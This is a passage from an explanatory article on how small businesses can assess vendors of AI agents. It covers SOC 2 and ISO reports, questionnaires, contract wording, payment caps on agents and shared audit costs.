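For the drafting assistant, the vendor's own statement and a short trial are probably enough. For the refund agent, the shop should read the whole report, try some awkward refunds on a copy of the agent, and get a warranty, but its own audit would rarely make sense. An agent that can pay suppliers justifies both an audit of its payment controls and a report on the current version. If the vendor refuses, the shop should keep payment authority with its staff.

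The agent's permissions matter more than its name. A drafting assistant that can read every customer's emails could cause a serious leak even if it can't send anything, so it would belong further down the table. The shop can also reduce the possible loss instead of collecting more evidence. If its bank caps the agent's payments at $5,000 a day, a fault that staff notice within two days can cost at most $10,000 in payments.

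The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* similarly advises customers to plan their audits according to the risk of each use, distinguishing critical uses from experiments, and to examine the vendor's suppliers.

### What buyers do with certificates

CBIZ found that the most common reason for getting one of these reports was a request from a customer or vendor. But it observes that often only IT staff review a SOC 2 report, and that they concentrate on the opinion and the exceptions. The customer's own controls get closer scrutiny in SOC 1 reports, because financial auditors rely on those reports. IT staff who skip the list of customer controls in a SOC 2 report may never learn that the shop was supposed to set the refund limit.

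Many buyers also use questionnaires. CBIZ cites a study by the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, in which 84% of companies used them to assess vendors but only 34% of vendor-risk specialists found them useful. Some questionnaires had more than 2,500 questions. CBIZ has a commercial reason to prefer SOC reports, but some Cyber Essentials holders have also complained about long questionnaires.

No survey appears to have measured how many customers open the reports they ask for. DeepDelver's account of large buyers who only ticked a box comes from one company's sales. Contract wording can encourage box-ticking, however. If a contract requires only "a SOC 2 report", a vendor can meet it with the cheapest one available, even one with an adverse opinion. The shop could instead require a yearly Type 2 report with an unqualified opinion that covers the refund agent and processing integrity.

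### Small buyers and small deployers

The SOC 2 reports in CBIZ's sample listed an average of 124 controls, and the system descriptions averaged 24 pages across both kinds of report. A shop with five employees won't read all that, but it can read the scope, the opinion, the exceptions and the list of customer controls in perhaps an hour. It can also add an ISO certificate to a CertSearch watchlist, which IAF says sends an alert if the certificate's status changes, for example to suspended.

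Small buyers can share the rest of the work. The EU regulation allows financial firms that use the same supplier to audit it together, and a trade association could arrange something similar for shops. If 200 shops each spend eight hours on the same vendor's report, the work takes 1,600 hours in total. It would take 240 if one specialist spent 40 hours on the report and each shop spent an hour on the specialist's summary. The vendor and its accountant would have to agree to this arrangement, because SOC 2 reports restrict who may use them.

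Clearer reports would also help. The AICPA's SOC 2 working group is examining whether the reports meet readers' needs. In November 2026 the AICPA also asked for comments on new rules for describing a vendor's system, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026).

Small deployers can get through an examination. METR had about 30 staff, and 17.6% of the reports in CBIZ's sample came from organisations with fewer than 100 employees. But small vendors often have fewer customers to share the cost. If a certificate costs $50,000 a year, a vendor with 1,000 customers has to recover $50 from each, while a vendor with ten has to recover $5,000. If customers demand a certificate for every drafting assistant, small vendors will have to leave the market or buy the cheapest report they can find.

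A customer might accept a Type 1 report in the first year if the contract requires a Type 2 report in the second, and keep the agent's permissions narrow until then. Customers can also pay for a test themselves, so that the vendor doesn't choose the assessor. For example, five shops could each contribute $4,000 to a $20,000 test of a small vendor's agent.
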